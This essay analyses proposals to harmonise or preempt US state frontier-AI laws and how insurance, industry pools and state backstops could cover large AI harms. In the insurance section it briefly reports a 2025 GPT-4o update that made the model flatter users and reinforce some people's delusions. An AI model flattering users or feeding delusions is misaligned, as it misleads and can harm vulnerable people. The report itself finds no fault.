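In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act, which offered a compromise between critics of state AI laws and safety advocates. The bill would require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. For three years, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. They could still enforce laws of general application and rules on what happens after a model's release.

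Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), but concludes that it would do more harm than good as written.

The case for federal rules rests mostly on the federal government's greater capacity. California can't make a developer's safety framework informative. xAI complies with the state's law by publishing what Bullock describes as a bare-bones document, whereas the Commerce Department could set a minimum quality for every developer's framework. Illinois lets developers choose and pay their own auditors, and Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause developers the least trouble. A federal office that licenses auditors could revoke the licence of one that approves everything. Uniform federal rules of this kind would cost developers more than the patchwork of state laws does, and the public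 would benefit.

Bullock objects that the draft would override far more than it replaces. Courts tend to look at what a state law does, whatever its wording. When California banned the sale of meat from pigs slaughtered in certain conditions, the Supreme Court treated the ban as an order to slaughterhouses, which only federal law may regulate. A state law on chatbots for children could fail in the same way if companies could comply only by retraining their models, and the draft contained no child safety rules to replace it. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* likewise finds the line between development and deployment hard to draw, since many state laws cover both.

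Even where the federal draft had an equivalent rule, it could be weaker. It gave developers 15 days to report most serious incidents, as California does, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. If the federal rule were a ceiling, meaning states could not require more, New York's officials might wait 12 days longer to hear about a stolen model. A federal floor would let New York keep its 72-hour deadline, but developers would then have two deadlines to meet. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complaining that the draft would turn the states' floor into "a federal ceiling".

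Groups' reactions matched their interests fairly closely. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists two technology trade associations among the supporters, and the union federation AFL-CIO and the consumer group Public Citizen among the critics. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the freeze, partly because they expected companies to use it in court against other state laws.

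### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan moved the safety provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July with four colleagues from both parties. Its preemption clause is much narrower. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. They would keep their laws on deployers, users and minors, along with laws that apply to everyone. An injured person could therefore still sue a developer under ordinary state tort law, so the bill would mainly affect who writes the rules on precaution and would not change the rules on compensation.

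This is close to what Bullock calls one-to-one preemption, in which Congress overrides state rules only on the matters its own rules cover. He considers it a reasonable compromise. The word "new" could mean that the laws of California, New York and Illinois survive because they came first, but the summary names those laws as the clause's target.

The bill would also change which developers have to comply. Instead of using the state laws' $500 million revenue threshold, it would cover developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. A company with $600 million in revenue and $800 million in such spending would have to publish a safety framework under New York's law but not under the federal one. A start-up with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in such spending would have to publish one only under the federal law. The largest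 developers would also need a licensed verifier to continuously assess whether their safeguards are good enough.

Another provision covers bans like the one that took Fable 5 away from its users. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days provisionally or 90 days under a final order, but would have to state the reasons and, if the developer asked, defend them at a hearing. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds. Developers and users would still bear the losses from a mistaken ban, but they would have a way to end it.

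Safety groups liked this version better. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, welcomed the narrower preemption in a statement that Capitol Releases carried. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) still called for changes. The sponsors argue in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office, that one national standard gives developers clear rules and prevents a patchwork.

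At the panel that Keith covered, Schruers also said that inconsistent rules burden smaller businesses most. That is true of laws on hiring tools or chatbots, but it gives little support to this bill, because the state frontier laws already put their heaviest duties on a few very large companies.

As of early December 2026, none of this is law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Then the Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would change the bill to override only state laws less protective than the federal standard. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not signed on to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. The bill lapses when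 the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, and someone will have to reintroduce it.

A floor would please the states, but someone would have to decide whether a state law is "more protective". One state might require reports within 24 hours for very few kinds of incident, and another within ten days for many. Courts would probably have to compare them, and until they did, developers would pay for lawyers and possibly for compliance with both.

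### Accepting another jurisdiction's compliance

Under mutual recognition, each jurisdiction keeps its own rule but accepts compliance with the other's. This removes duplication without requiring the jurisdictions to agree on a common text.

California's frontier law allows limited, one-way recognition of federal rules. The state's emergency services office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least equivalent to California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead. The clause covers only incident reports, so the developer would still have to publish its safety framework under California's rules.

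In the two-state example, accepting shared paperwork saves the developer $1 million and leaves harm unchanged. If the strict state went further and accepted the lax state's whole programme as equivalent, the developer would choose the cheaper programme, and the weaker rule would in effect apply in both states. People in the strict state would then suffer $3 million more harm a year.

For this reason, regulators tend to check each other first. American and EU authorities spent years assessing each other's inspectors before agreeing, by 2019, to rely on each other's inspections of factories that make medicines for people. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026), a law student's essay, suggests copying the EU's system for personal data, in which the European Commission decides whether a foreign country protects data adequately. Recognition under that system can fail, as it did when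 the EU's highest court struck down arrangements with the United States in 2015 and again in 2020. Thousands of companies had to find another legal basis for their data transfers.

### Shared standards and shared principles

A technical standard specifies how to test or document something. A shared standard reduces duplication between jurisdictions, and each can still decide what results to require.

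The EU relies heavily on the harmonised standards whose delay pushed up compliance costs. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, and a developer that follows them is presumed to comply with the parts of the AI Act they cover. This presumption matters most to small firms, which can least afford lawyers.

For general-purpose models, the EU has used a voluntary code of practice since July 2025. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Meta has the same legal duties as the others but must show compliance another way. So the code mainly reduces legal uncertainty for those who sign.

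Regulators can also publish a crosswalk, which matches the requirements of one framework to those of another. Singapore's media regulator and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology have done this for their voluntary AI frameworks. Fritz and Giardini prefer measures like this to a universal rulebook, because countries have different interests and values and won't agree on one. A crosswalk spares a company from writing its documents twice, but gives it no legal protection if a regulator disagrees with it.

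*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a more ambitious design, in which a system would receive five scores, for risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. A jurisdiction would permit a use only if every score met its local threshold. Regulators and insurers could both read the resulting certificate. Jurisdictions could share evidence and still decide how strict to be, but the design needs agreed tests for qualities such as alignment, which researchers are far from having.

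Companies supply much of the expertise used to write standards, and they have a reason to prefer tests they already pass. If a court or regulator then treats compliance with a badly written standard as proof of reasonable care, victims bear the loss.

International principles do even less to align the rules. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024, and the EU, Britain and the United States signed on the first day. Countries that join must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI is used, and provide remedies for violations. But for private companies, each country may either apply the convention's obligations or take "other appropriate measures". Two countries could therefore both comply while a developer faces different costs in each and an injured person has different chances of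 compensation.

### Voluntary accords and private contracts

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of control: monitoring of models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an external auditor, and an independent board committee. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

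The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* describes it as an attempt to sidestep new government rules. The accord also names no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so six auditors could reach conclusions that can't be compared.

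Developers pay for the accord's precautions and can stop at any time. The accord gives victims no right to compensation, but it could help them indirectly. Courts judging carelessness often look at what competitors normally do, so if the accord makes outside auditors the norm, a developer without one may find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care. The accord might also delay legislation by making it seem less urgent, although it suggests that its measures might one day become law.

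Contracts and insurance conditions can align companies' behaviour without government action, since an insurer or a large customer can demand the same audit in every country. Developers pay first, and the business customers who negotiated the terms gain most. People outside the contract have no say in its terms, and insurers have little reason to protect them where nobody is liable for harming them.

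### Choosing one law, and using trade

Countries or states can keep their different rules and agree only on whose law governs each case. Krauss proposes applying the law of the place of sale. This would stop jurisdictions from shifting costs onto one another, but it would not solve the other problems that differing rules cause. It also fails for free products, which have no place of sale, and, unless an exception is added, for victims who bought nothing.

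Trager and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, address the opposite problem, a country that keeps its rules lax because the harm falls elsewhere. They propose an international body that would certify whole jurisdictions, leaving each government to regulate its own developers. Members would refuse to import goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and might withhold inputs such as advanced chips from those jurisdictions. Similarly, in aviation, a UN agency audits how well each country supervises its airlines, and some governments ban airlines based in countries that do badly.

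Trade conditions can give a government reason to adopt a rule it would otherwise reject. In the earlier example of a race to the bottom, the home government rejected a rule that would have left its country $6 million a year worse off on average. If staying uncertified cost the country more than that in lost trade, the government would adopt the rule, and the world would gain $25 million a year.

The plan works badly against large countries. Members might shut out a small exporter, but they would hesitate to refuse goods from the United States or China, where the leading developers are. Customs officers also can't tell whether someone used an uncertified model to design a machine part. When members enforce the ban, their own users face higher prices and lose access to some products.

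### The case for keeping differences

People in different places value the same protection differently. Suppose a human check on AI medical advice would cost $2 million a year in each of two states. Residents of one state value the check at $5 million a year. In the other, many people have no doctor nearby and the check would slow down the only advice they can get, so residents value it at $1 million. Requiring the check in both states produces a net gain of $2 million a year, while requiring it only in the first produces $3 million. Having different rules is therefore worthwhile as long as it causes less than $1 million a year of duplicated work.

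States also learn from one another. Fiefia calls them "laboratories of democracy", and the frontier laws do allow some comparisons. Illinois will soon have audits that California lacks, and officials can compare what developers report in 72 hours with what they report in 15 days. But if developers apply the strictest safeguard everywhere, officials can't use accident rates to tell which law worked. Comparing states also teaches little about catastrophes that may never have happened.

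The most persuasive argument, at least for a technology that changes this quickly, concerns mistakes. Suppose any legislature has a 10 per cent chance of choosing a bad rule that costs $20 million a year per state. If 50 states choose separately, about five get it wrong, at a cost of $100 million, and they can see 45 others doing better. If Congress chooses for everyone, the expected loss is the same, but it takes the form of a 10 per cent chance of losing $1 billion a year with no better example nearby. (States that copy each other's text, as the frontier states did, lose some of this protection.)

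Insurers face the same trade-off. One national rule would give them more comparable claims and let them charge less for uncertainty. But a court ruling that reinterpreted the rule would affect every policy at once. The earlier ruling on AI advice cost an insurer $2.2 million on 1,000 policies in one jurisdiction. If the insurer had spread those policies evenly over 50 states with separate laws, a ruling in one state would have cost it $44,000.

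A mistaken national rule can also be hard to correct. The Great American AI Act draft would have expired after three years, but Fiefia told the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Bullock worries about a longer delay. States have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, so preemption could leave the country with a 2026 framework long after advances in models had made it outdated.

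These arguments are strongest for harms that stay local. Fiefia would leave fraud, deepfakes and children's safety to the states and give the federal government the catastrophic risks that cross state lines. That division seems sensible, because a state that tolerates a reckless frontier developer puts people elsewhere at risk, and its voters alone shouldn't decide the rules. The same reasoning applies between countries, but there is no international equivalent of Congress to impose a rule.

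The table sets the options against the four groups. It assumes that ordinary liability law stays in force unless a row mentions otherwise.

| Option | What it removes | Developers | Users | The public | Insurers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common minimum | The laxest rules | Pay more in lax places and still face extra rules elsewhere | Safer products where rules were lax, perhaps at higher prices | Gains where rules were lax | Fewer accidents, but still many laws to price |
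| Preemption with a weak federal rule | Duplication and stricter state rules | Save the most | Less protection, for a small saving at best | Bears more harm, especially if the rule also blocks lawsuits | More accidents, but fewer successful claims if the rule blocks lawsuits |
| Preemption with a strong federal rule | Duplication and laxer state rules | Pay for more precaution, but meet one set of rules | Safer products, perhaps at higher prices | Gains, unless the rule blocks lawsuits | Easier pricing, but one ruling affects every policy |
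| Mutual recognition | Duplication | Save, small exporters most of all | May get products sooner | Unaffected if the rules are equivalent, worse off if not | Little change |
| Shared technical standards | Repeated testing and some legal uncertainty | Save once the standards exist | Can compare products more easily | Depends on how good the standard is | Gain a yardstick for pricing |
| Law of the place of sale | Cost export | Can price by region | Pay for their own jurisdiction's rules | Strangers need an exception | Know which law governs customers' claims |
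| Certified jurisdictions with trade conditions | Lax rules abroad | Lose markets if based in an uncertified place | Lose some imports | Gains if large countries take part | Fewer accidents that start abroad |
| Voluntary accord | Some differences in company practice | Pay for auditors, and can stop | No new rights | No new rights | Better information, if they see the audits |
| Contracts and insurance conditions | Some differences in company practice | Pay for tests and premiums | Business customers gain more than consumers | Gains mainly where somebody is liable | Earn premiums and set the conditions |

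## Harms that private insurers cannot cover

Aligning the rules can settle who owes compensation, but it doesn't give that party any more money. For most accidents this hardly matters, because an insurer pays. An uninsurable harm is a finite loss that private insurers won't cover in full at a price buyers will pay.

A risk is insurable when four conditions hold:

1. Losses are mostly independent, so one claim doesn't make others more likely.
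2. The insurer can estimate how often losses will happen and what they will cost.
3. The insurer could survive the largest possible loss.
4. Buyers will pay the premium that results.

Insurers can judge whether a risk is insurable using nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. According to CSIS, the Geneva Association applied them to generative AI in October 2025 and found three outright failures, five serious difficulties and one pass. CSIS lists the maximum possible loss and insurers' lack of information about their customers as two of the failures, but it gives the third as loss frequency in one place and average loss in another.

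### When one model fails everywhere

In the earlier pooling example, 1,000 firms each had a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million in a year, and about ten of them did. Suppose instead that their losses are correlated because all 1,000 use the same AI model, and the whole risk comes from a 1 per cent chance each year that the model fails everywhere at once. Expected losses are still $10 million a year, but insurers receive no claims in most years and $1 billion in claims in a year when the model fails.

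The insurer must be able to pay that $1 billion in any year. Investors might want an extra 5 per cent a year for putting their capital at risk. If losses were independent, the insurer might need $6 million beyond its premiums for a bad year, which would cost $300,000, or $300 per firm. With the shared model it needs $990 million, which costs $49.5 million. Before expenses, the premium rises from $10,300 to $59,500 per firm. Each firm's expected loss is still $10,000, so most would not buy the insurance.

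Real risks are only partly correlated. If an insurer sells *n* policies, each with losses that have a standard deviation of σ (a measure of how widely they vary), and any two policies have a correlation of ρ, then the average loss per policy has a standard deviation of

σ√[(1 − ρ)/*n* + ρ]

In the example, σ is about $99,500. If losses are uncorrelated, selling 1,000 policies reduces the standard deviation of the average loss to about $3,150. If the correlation is 0.05, the same number of policies reduces it only to about $22,500. Even a million policies would reduce it only to $22,200, because pooling removes only the risk that customers do not share.

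*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80 per cent of AI deployments. A 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model flatter users and reinforce some people's delusions, and it reached everyone who used the model before OpenAI reversed it about a week later. A failure could do less damage than this suggests, because developers offer several models that fail in different ways and many businesses keep a backup from another supplier. Researchers have also demonstrated attacks that spread from one AI agent to another, but none has yet caused a major loss. The correlation between users' losses is therefore probably well below one, though even 0.05 was enough to undermine risk pooling.

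Insurers can refuse to cover failures that originate in the underlying model. The business that uses the model then bears the loss, unless it can show that its own engineering was at fault. To determine the cause, a claims investigator might have to run the same prompts on the model without the business's software around it. Trout and colleagues expect few claims to be large enough to justify the effort.

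### Odds, size and price

The odds are hard to estimate because AI losses vary so much. CSIS lists cases of systems confidently producing false statements, with amounts ranging from 812 Canadian dollars over an airline chatbot's invented refund policy to a $110 million defamation claim against Google. AI also changes faster than claims data arrive. Trout and colleagues point out that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone doubles about every four months, while insurers can take a year or more to learn from a claim.

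AIUC, the insurer that published the report, found that recorded incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while usage grew about 4.5-fold a year, so recorded incidents per use fell by about 80 per cent over the two years. Trout and colleagues consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions. They also think the worst incidents are getting worse, which matters more for insurance because insurers can price frequent small losses much more easily than rare enormous ones.

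Scarce data needn't rule out insurance. Trout and colleagues note that nuclear insurers were pricing accidents accurately by the 1970s with very little experience, helped by engineers who inspected the plants. But AI models change faster than reactors, so an inspection goes out of date sooner. Insurers also can't examine some of the most capable models, because developers restrict access to them. CSIS reports that the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that this leaves insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

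Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes that cost less than $50 billion and almost none above that. But Verisk's *Global Insured Catastrophe Losses Now Expected to Average $171 Billion Annually* (2026) estimates that insurers should expect to pay $171 billion for natural disasters in an average year. The $50 billion limit therefore seems to reflect how much insurers will risk on a single hazard they can't yet model, more than how much money they have.

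In the Geneva Association's survey, more than two-thirds of businesses said they would pay at least 10 per cent more for insurance that covers generative AI, but the shared model in the example made cover nearly six times as expensive.

### Two warnings about capacity

Trout and colleagues warn that an AI disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the American economy several trillion dollars over five years. This is a scenario, not a forecast, as Insurance Business notes. The report's 37 authors include researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, but they don't necessarily endorse every claim. Trout works for AIUC, which sells more cover when businesses worry about being uninsured. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026), some industry figures consider such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products.

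Trout and colleagues base their figure of trillions on analogies with published cyberattack scenarios and the attacks of 11 September 2001, not on a model of an AI accident. After the 2001 attacks, insurers withdrew terrorism cover, which grounded aircraft and stopped construction projects because lenders required insurance. They argue that an AI disaster could similarly lead insurers to withdraw cover, businesses to stop adopting AI, and investors to sell.

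The paper's figures for 2001 suggest a much smaller multiplier. In 2026 dollars, it puts the direct loss of life and property at $56 billion and the total cost at about $150 billion, or 2.7 times as much. At that ratio, $100 billion of direct AI damage would bring the total cost to $270 billion. A total of $3 trillion would be thirty times the direct damage. That is possible, since investment in AI now drives a good deal of American growth and a loss of confidence could end it. But most of the estimated cost would then come from investors' reactions, which liability insurers don't cover.

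When Anthropic registered to sell shares to the public, it warned investors that any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might lack the capacity or expertise needed after a catastrophic AI incident, the National Law Review reports. It also said it might be unable to buy some kinds of AI cover.

Companies use such filings to list everything that could go wrong, partly so that shareholders can't later claim they weren't warned. Risks take up nearly a third of Anthropic's 335-page filing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The statement is therefore weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, but better evidence of what insurance is available, because a company that wants cover has presumably asked insurers what they will sell.

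### When the developer cannot pay either

The developer must pay any damages above its insurer's limit, but it may be judgment-proof, meaning that its assets are too small to pay them in full. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) shows that this reduces safety as well as compensation. In a simple model, a strictly liable developer chooses its spending on care, *x*, to minimise *x + p(x)h*, where *p(x)* is the probability of an accident and *h* is the harm it would cause. If the developer's assets, *y*, are smaller than *h*, it minimises *x + p(x)y* instead and takes too little care.

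In the opening example, an event that would cost bystanders $4 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year. Suppose the strictly liable developer has $1 billion in assets and can buy only $50 million of cover for the event. If the event happens, the developer and insurer together pay $1.05 billion. The other $2.95 billion goes unpaid, which averages $2.95 million a year.

The table compares this case with the two original ones. The insurer still charges 20 per cent for expenses and margin, and the pass-through is still 75 per cent. The developer's share now includes $1 million a year for the chance of losing all its assets, a cost it doesn't pass on.

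| Who bears the cost ($ million a year, on average) | Lax jurisdiction | Strict, all claims paid | Strict, limited cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users, as uncompensated losses | 6.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Users, as higher prices | 0 | 9.0 | 5.4 |
| Developer | 0 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| The public | 4.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Total | 10.0 | 12.0 | 11.2 |

Strict liability now shifts only about a quarter of the rare event's cost away from the public. Users are $600,000 a year better off than in the lax jurisdiction, instead of $3 million worse off, because they fund very little protection for bystanders.

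The developer also has less incentive to prevent harm. In an earlier example, a safeguard costing $1 million a year halved the chance of the event and so prevented $2 million of expected harm. Installing it would now save the developer $500,000 a year and its insurer $25,000, which together is less than the safeguard costs, so the developer won't install it.

Shavell found that negligence can work better in this situation. If a court would treat the safeguard as reasonable care, a developer that installs it owes nothing after an accident. Installing it therefore saves the $1.05 million a year that the developer and its insurer would otherwise expect to pay, which is slightly more than the safeguard costs. Expected harm falls to $2 million. Bystanders bear all of that, but they are better off than under strict liability, where they bore $2.95 million. However, the court has to know which precautions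 were reasonable, and it may not know this for a new AI model.

The biggest developers could survive a $4 billion claim. CBS News reported that investors were expected to value Anthropic at more than $1 trillion, and the company agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. But even they could not cover every claim. Experts worry that AI could help somebody start a pandemic, and Trout and colleagues put the direct health-related cost of COVID-19 at more than $10 trillion in the United States alone. A developer that had contributed to a pandemic would probably also see its share price collapse just when it needed to raise money.

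### Adding more payers

Governments could require developers to buy insurance. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for this, with nuclear power as the model. A requirement stops developers from choosing to go uninsured, but it can't make insurers offer more cover. If the law required $500 million of cover and no insurer would sell more than $50 million, the law would in effect ban the product.

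An industry pool gets around the lack of private cover by making developers insure one another. Trout and colleagues favour a mutual insurer for frontier developers, and Afroze proposes one for businesses that use AI agents, modelled on the clubs through which shipowners have shared liability since 1855. Members of a pool have a reason to check each other's safety work, because they would pay for each other's accidents. But an AI disaster might drive away every developer's customers at once, so members could owe contributions when they were least able to pay.

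Investors outside the insurance industry can also take some of the risk. Buyers of a catastrophe bond put up money in advance, collect high interest, and lose their money if a specified disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that frontier developers could issue such bonds. Victims could be sure of the money because investors would already have put it up. But the interest would be expensive for developers, and somebody would still have to estimate the odds of a disaster. In cyber insurance, these bonds provide only about half a per cent of the cover.

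A state backstop is a government promise to pay the losses that other sources don't cover. The table shows how each scheme would divide the $4 billion. The pool has ten members, and each owes up to $200 million after an accident. The developer that caused the accident has no money left to contribute.

| $ million | Insurers | Developer at fault | Other developers | Taxpayers | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
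| Strict liability alone | 50 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 2,950 |
| Compulsory cover of $500 million, if insurers sell it | 500 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 2,500 |
| Industry pool | 50 | 1,000 | 1,800 | 0 | 1,150 |
| Industry pool and state backstop | 50 | 1,000 | 1,800 | 1,150 | 0 |

The backstop spreads the cost without reducing what the public pays in total, since taxpayers and victims both belong to the public. Split among 100 million taxpayers, $1.15 billion is $11.50 each, which hurts far less than losing a home or a livelihood.

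### Nuclear power and terrorism

In the 1950s American electricity companies hesitated to build reactors because one accident could bankrupt them, and insurers wouldn't cover the full risk. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Operators had to buy private insurance, which Tran puts at $50 million to $65 million, and the federal government guaranteed further compensation above it. Congress has since replaced most of that guarantee with the industry's own money. The Act, which now runs until 2065, works like this:

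1. **Private insurance** pays the first $500 million.
2. **All reactor operators** then contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, at no more than about $25 million a year. With some 95 reactors, that comes to roughly $15 billion. (Trout and colleagues give an older figure of about $13 billion.)
3. **Beyond that**, operators owe nothing more. Congress has promised to consider further compensation, but it would have to pass a law to provide the money.

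A scheme of this size would cover all the losses from a $4 billion event, with insurers paying $500 million and the industry paying $3.5 billion. After a $100 billion disaster, Congress or the victims would have to bear about $85 billion of the losses.

CSIS recommends preparing a layered backstop on this model but warns against copying it directly. The United States has roughly a hundred reactors in known places under one regulator, and an accident at one of them is a single, visible event. An AI model runs inside many businesses, and its failure might appear as thousands of separate losses, so the law would have to define in advance which failures count. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers argued until 2024 over whether a $1.4 billion loss fell under an exclusion for acts of war. There are also far fewer frontier developers than reactors, and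 six developers would each have to promise $2.5 billion to match the nuclear industry's $15 billion.

American terrorism insurance relies much more on the government. Under the terms Congress renewed in 2019, each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20 per cent of its previous year's premiums in the covered lines. The government then pays 80 per cent of the insurer's remaining losses, up to $100 billion a year for the whole programme. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $700 million in losses would pay $300 million, and the government $400 million. The Treasury can recover some of its money later through a surcharge on policyholders, but it charges insurers nothing beforehand. Trout and colleagues call the programme a subsidy and cite evidence that it has made people less careful, whereas the nuclear scheme has earned the government a modest profit.

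CSIS argues that if private insurers prove able to cover AI losses, a government backstop "would never trigger and thus would cost nothing". The Treasury might indeed spend nothing. But a free guarantee can lead developers to take more risk from the day it starts, and the resulting losses would fall on people hurt in accidents too small to trigger it.

### Private profits and public losses

Tran questions whether public money should cover AI harms. During the COVID-19 pandemic, international schemes compensated people injured by vaccines regardless of fault, even in war zones and countries with weak courts. Tran thinks this no-fault approach could suit AI, where victims struggle to prove what went wrong. But vaccines protected everyone, so there was a good case for sharing their risks. AI companies mostly work for commercial gain, and a public scheme could leave them with the profits while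 taxpayers covered the losses. Tran also considers the rescues that governments and the International Monetary Fund organise in financial crises a poor precedent, because delay after an AI accident may do less damage than delay in a bank run.

Another problem is that AI can cause several kinds of harm. Tran sorts risks by their complexity and by how quickly they require a response. A reactor accident has a known source and long-lasting effects, while a financial crash is complicated and needs action within days. AI could cause either, as well as slow damage such as the spread of unreliable information, so a fund designed for one would suit the others poorly. Tran finds state funding easier to defend where the government deploys the system or helps develop it.

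Taxpayers are exposed even if the government refuses to create a backstop. After a catastrophe, it would almost certainly help the victims and perhaps rescue the companies, and developers know this. Trout lists the expectation of a bailout among the reasons companies take too little care. If the government is going to pay anyway, it is better off charging developers for the backstop in advance.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the state act as insurer of last resort. Every covered developer would have to pay a fee based on its own risk, and the money would help fund safety research. Because there is no record of past claims, officials would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including the developers' own, and would reward answers in a way designed to encourage honesty.

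In the example, the fee for the unpaid part of the rare event would be $2.95 million a year. The safeguard that the developer refused to buy would halve the fee, saving $1.475 million. The developer and its insurer would also save $525,000 on their own payments, bringing the total saving to $2 million, which equals the harm prevented. The developer would now spend the $1 million on the safeguard. This answers much of the objection about private profits, provided the fee is roughly right. If experts put the chance of the event at one in ten thousand when it is really one in a thousand, the fee is $295,000 and taxpayers subsidise the other nine-tenths of the risk. No fee could cover a harm too large for any government to pay for.

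### How caps move costs between countries

A nuclear accident can contaminate several countries, so governments wrote treaties about who pays. The Paris Convention of 1960 covers much of western Europe, and the Vienna Convention of 1963 has members mostly in eastern Europe and other regions. Under both, the operator alone is strictly liable and must carry insurance. Victims sue in the country where the accident happened, and other members enforce the judgment. These rules spare nuclear victims most of the uncertainty about courts, laws and assets that a person hurt by a foreign AI product faces.

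The treaties set widely different minimums for operator liability. The original Vienna Convention required only $5 million, at the 1963 value of gold. A 1997 revision raised this to about $400 million, but only for countries that have joined the revision. The revised Paris Convention, in force since 2022, requires operators to be liable for at least €700 million. Most Paris members also belong to a supplementary agreement, under which the government of the country where the accident happened tops this up to €1.2 billion and all members together add another €300 million.

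Suppose an accident does €2 billion of damage, half of it across the border. If the country limits its operator's liability to €700 million, the operator pays that amount, the country's taxpayers pay €500 million, members jointly pay €300 million, and victims are left with €500 million in uncompensated losses. If the limit is €1.2 billion, the operator pays the taxpayers' share and nothing changes for anyone abroad. The top-up therefore makes a country that favours its own operator with a lower limit pay the difference itself. Without the agreement, victims' uncompensated losses would be €1.3 billion under the lower limit and €800 million under the higher one, and foreigners would bear half of the difference.

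When a country outside the nuclear liability treaties has an accident, its neighbours may have to pay for all of their own damage. The Soviet Union had joined none of them when a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in 1986, and it paid foreign victims nothing. British taxpayers compensated farmers in Wales and Cumbria for sheep too contaminated to sell.

Removing the cap on an operator's liability doesn't ensure that the operator can pay. Japan sets no limit, but the owner of the Fukushima plant could not have paid for the 2011 disaster alone, and the government has advanced it trillions of yen for compensation. For oil spills, an international fund collects levies from companies that receive oil by sea. Members of its most generous tier can draw on about $1 billion per spill. An AI fund could similarly charge businesses based on how much AI they use, so that countries that benefit more would contribute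 more.

No such agreement exists for AI. Suppose the developer can pay, all its assets are in its home country, and a quarter of the $4 billion harm falls there and the rest abroad. If the home country lowers its cap on damages from $3 billion to $1 billion, the developer saves $2 billion. Foreign victims lose $1.5 billion of that and domestic victims lose $500 million, so the home government has an incentive to lower the cap.

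When a developer is bankrupt, differing caps on damages can also shift compensation from one country's victims to another's. Suppose two countries each suffer $2 billion of harm, and only $1.05 billion is available. If neither has a cap and a bankruptcy court divides the money in proportion to the claims, victims in each country get $525 million. If one country caps damages at $500 million, its victims get $210 million and the other country's get $840 million. The cap moves $315 million from one group of victims to the other and saves the developer nothing. Each country therefore has a reason to raise its own cap, even when there is no more money to collect.

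## Harms with no upper bound

Dividing a loss between payers takes a number to divide, such as the $4 billion that the rare event would cost bystanders. Some of the harm that people fear from AI has no agreed number, and they call it unbounded. They can mean four different things by that:

1. Nobody knows the size of the loss. A hidden flaw in a coding agent might cost users $10 million or $10 billion, but it will cost some finite amount, and claims data will gradually show how much.
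2. The loss is larger than any payer's wealth. US agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they assess regulations, according to AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). At that rate, an accident that killed a million people would cost $10 trillion.
3. The average loss does not exist. Every accident costs a finite amount, but enormous ones are common enough to make the average infinite.
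4. The loss leaves nobody to compensate. Human extinction is the extreme case, and a disaster that stopped the courts from working would have much the same effect.

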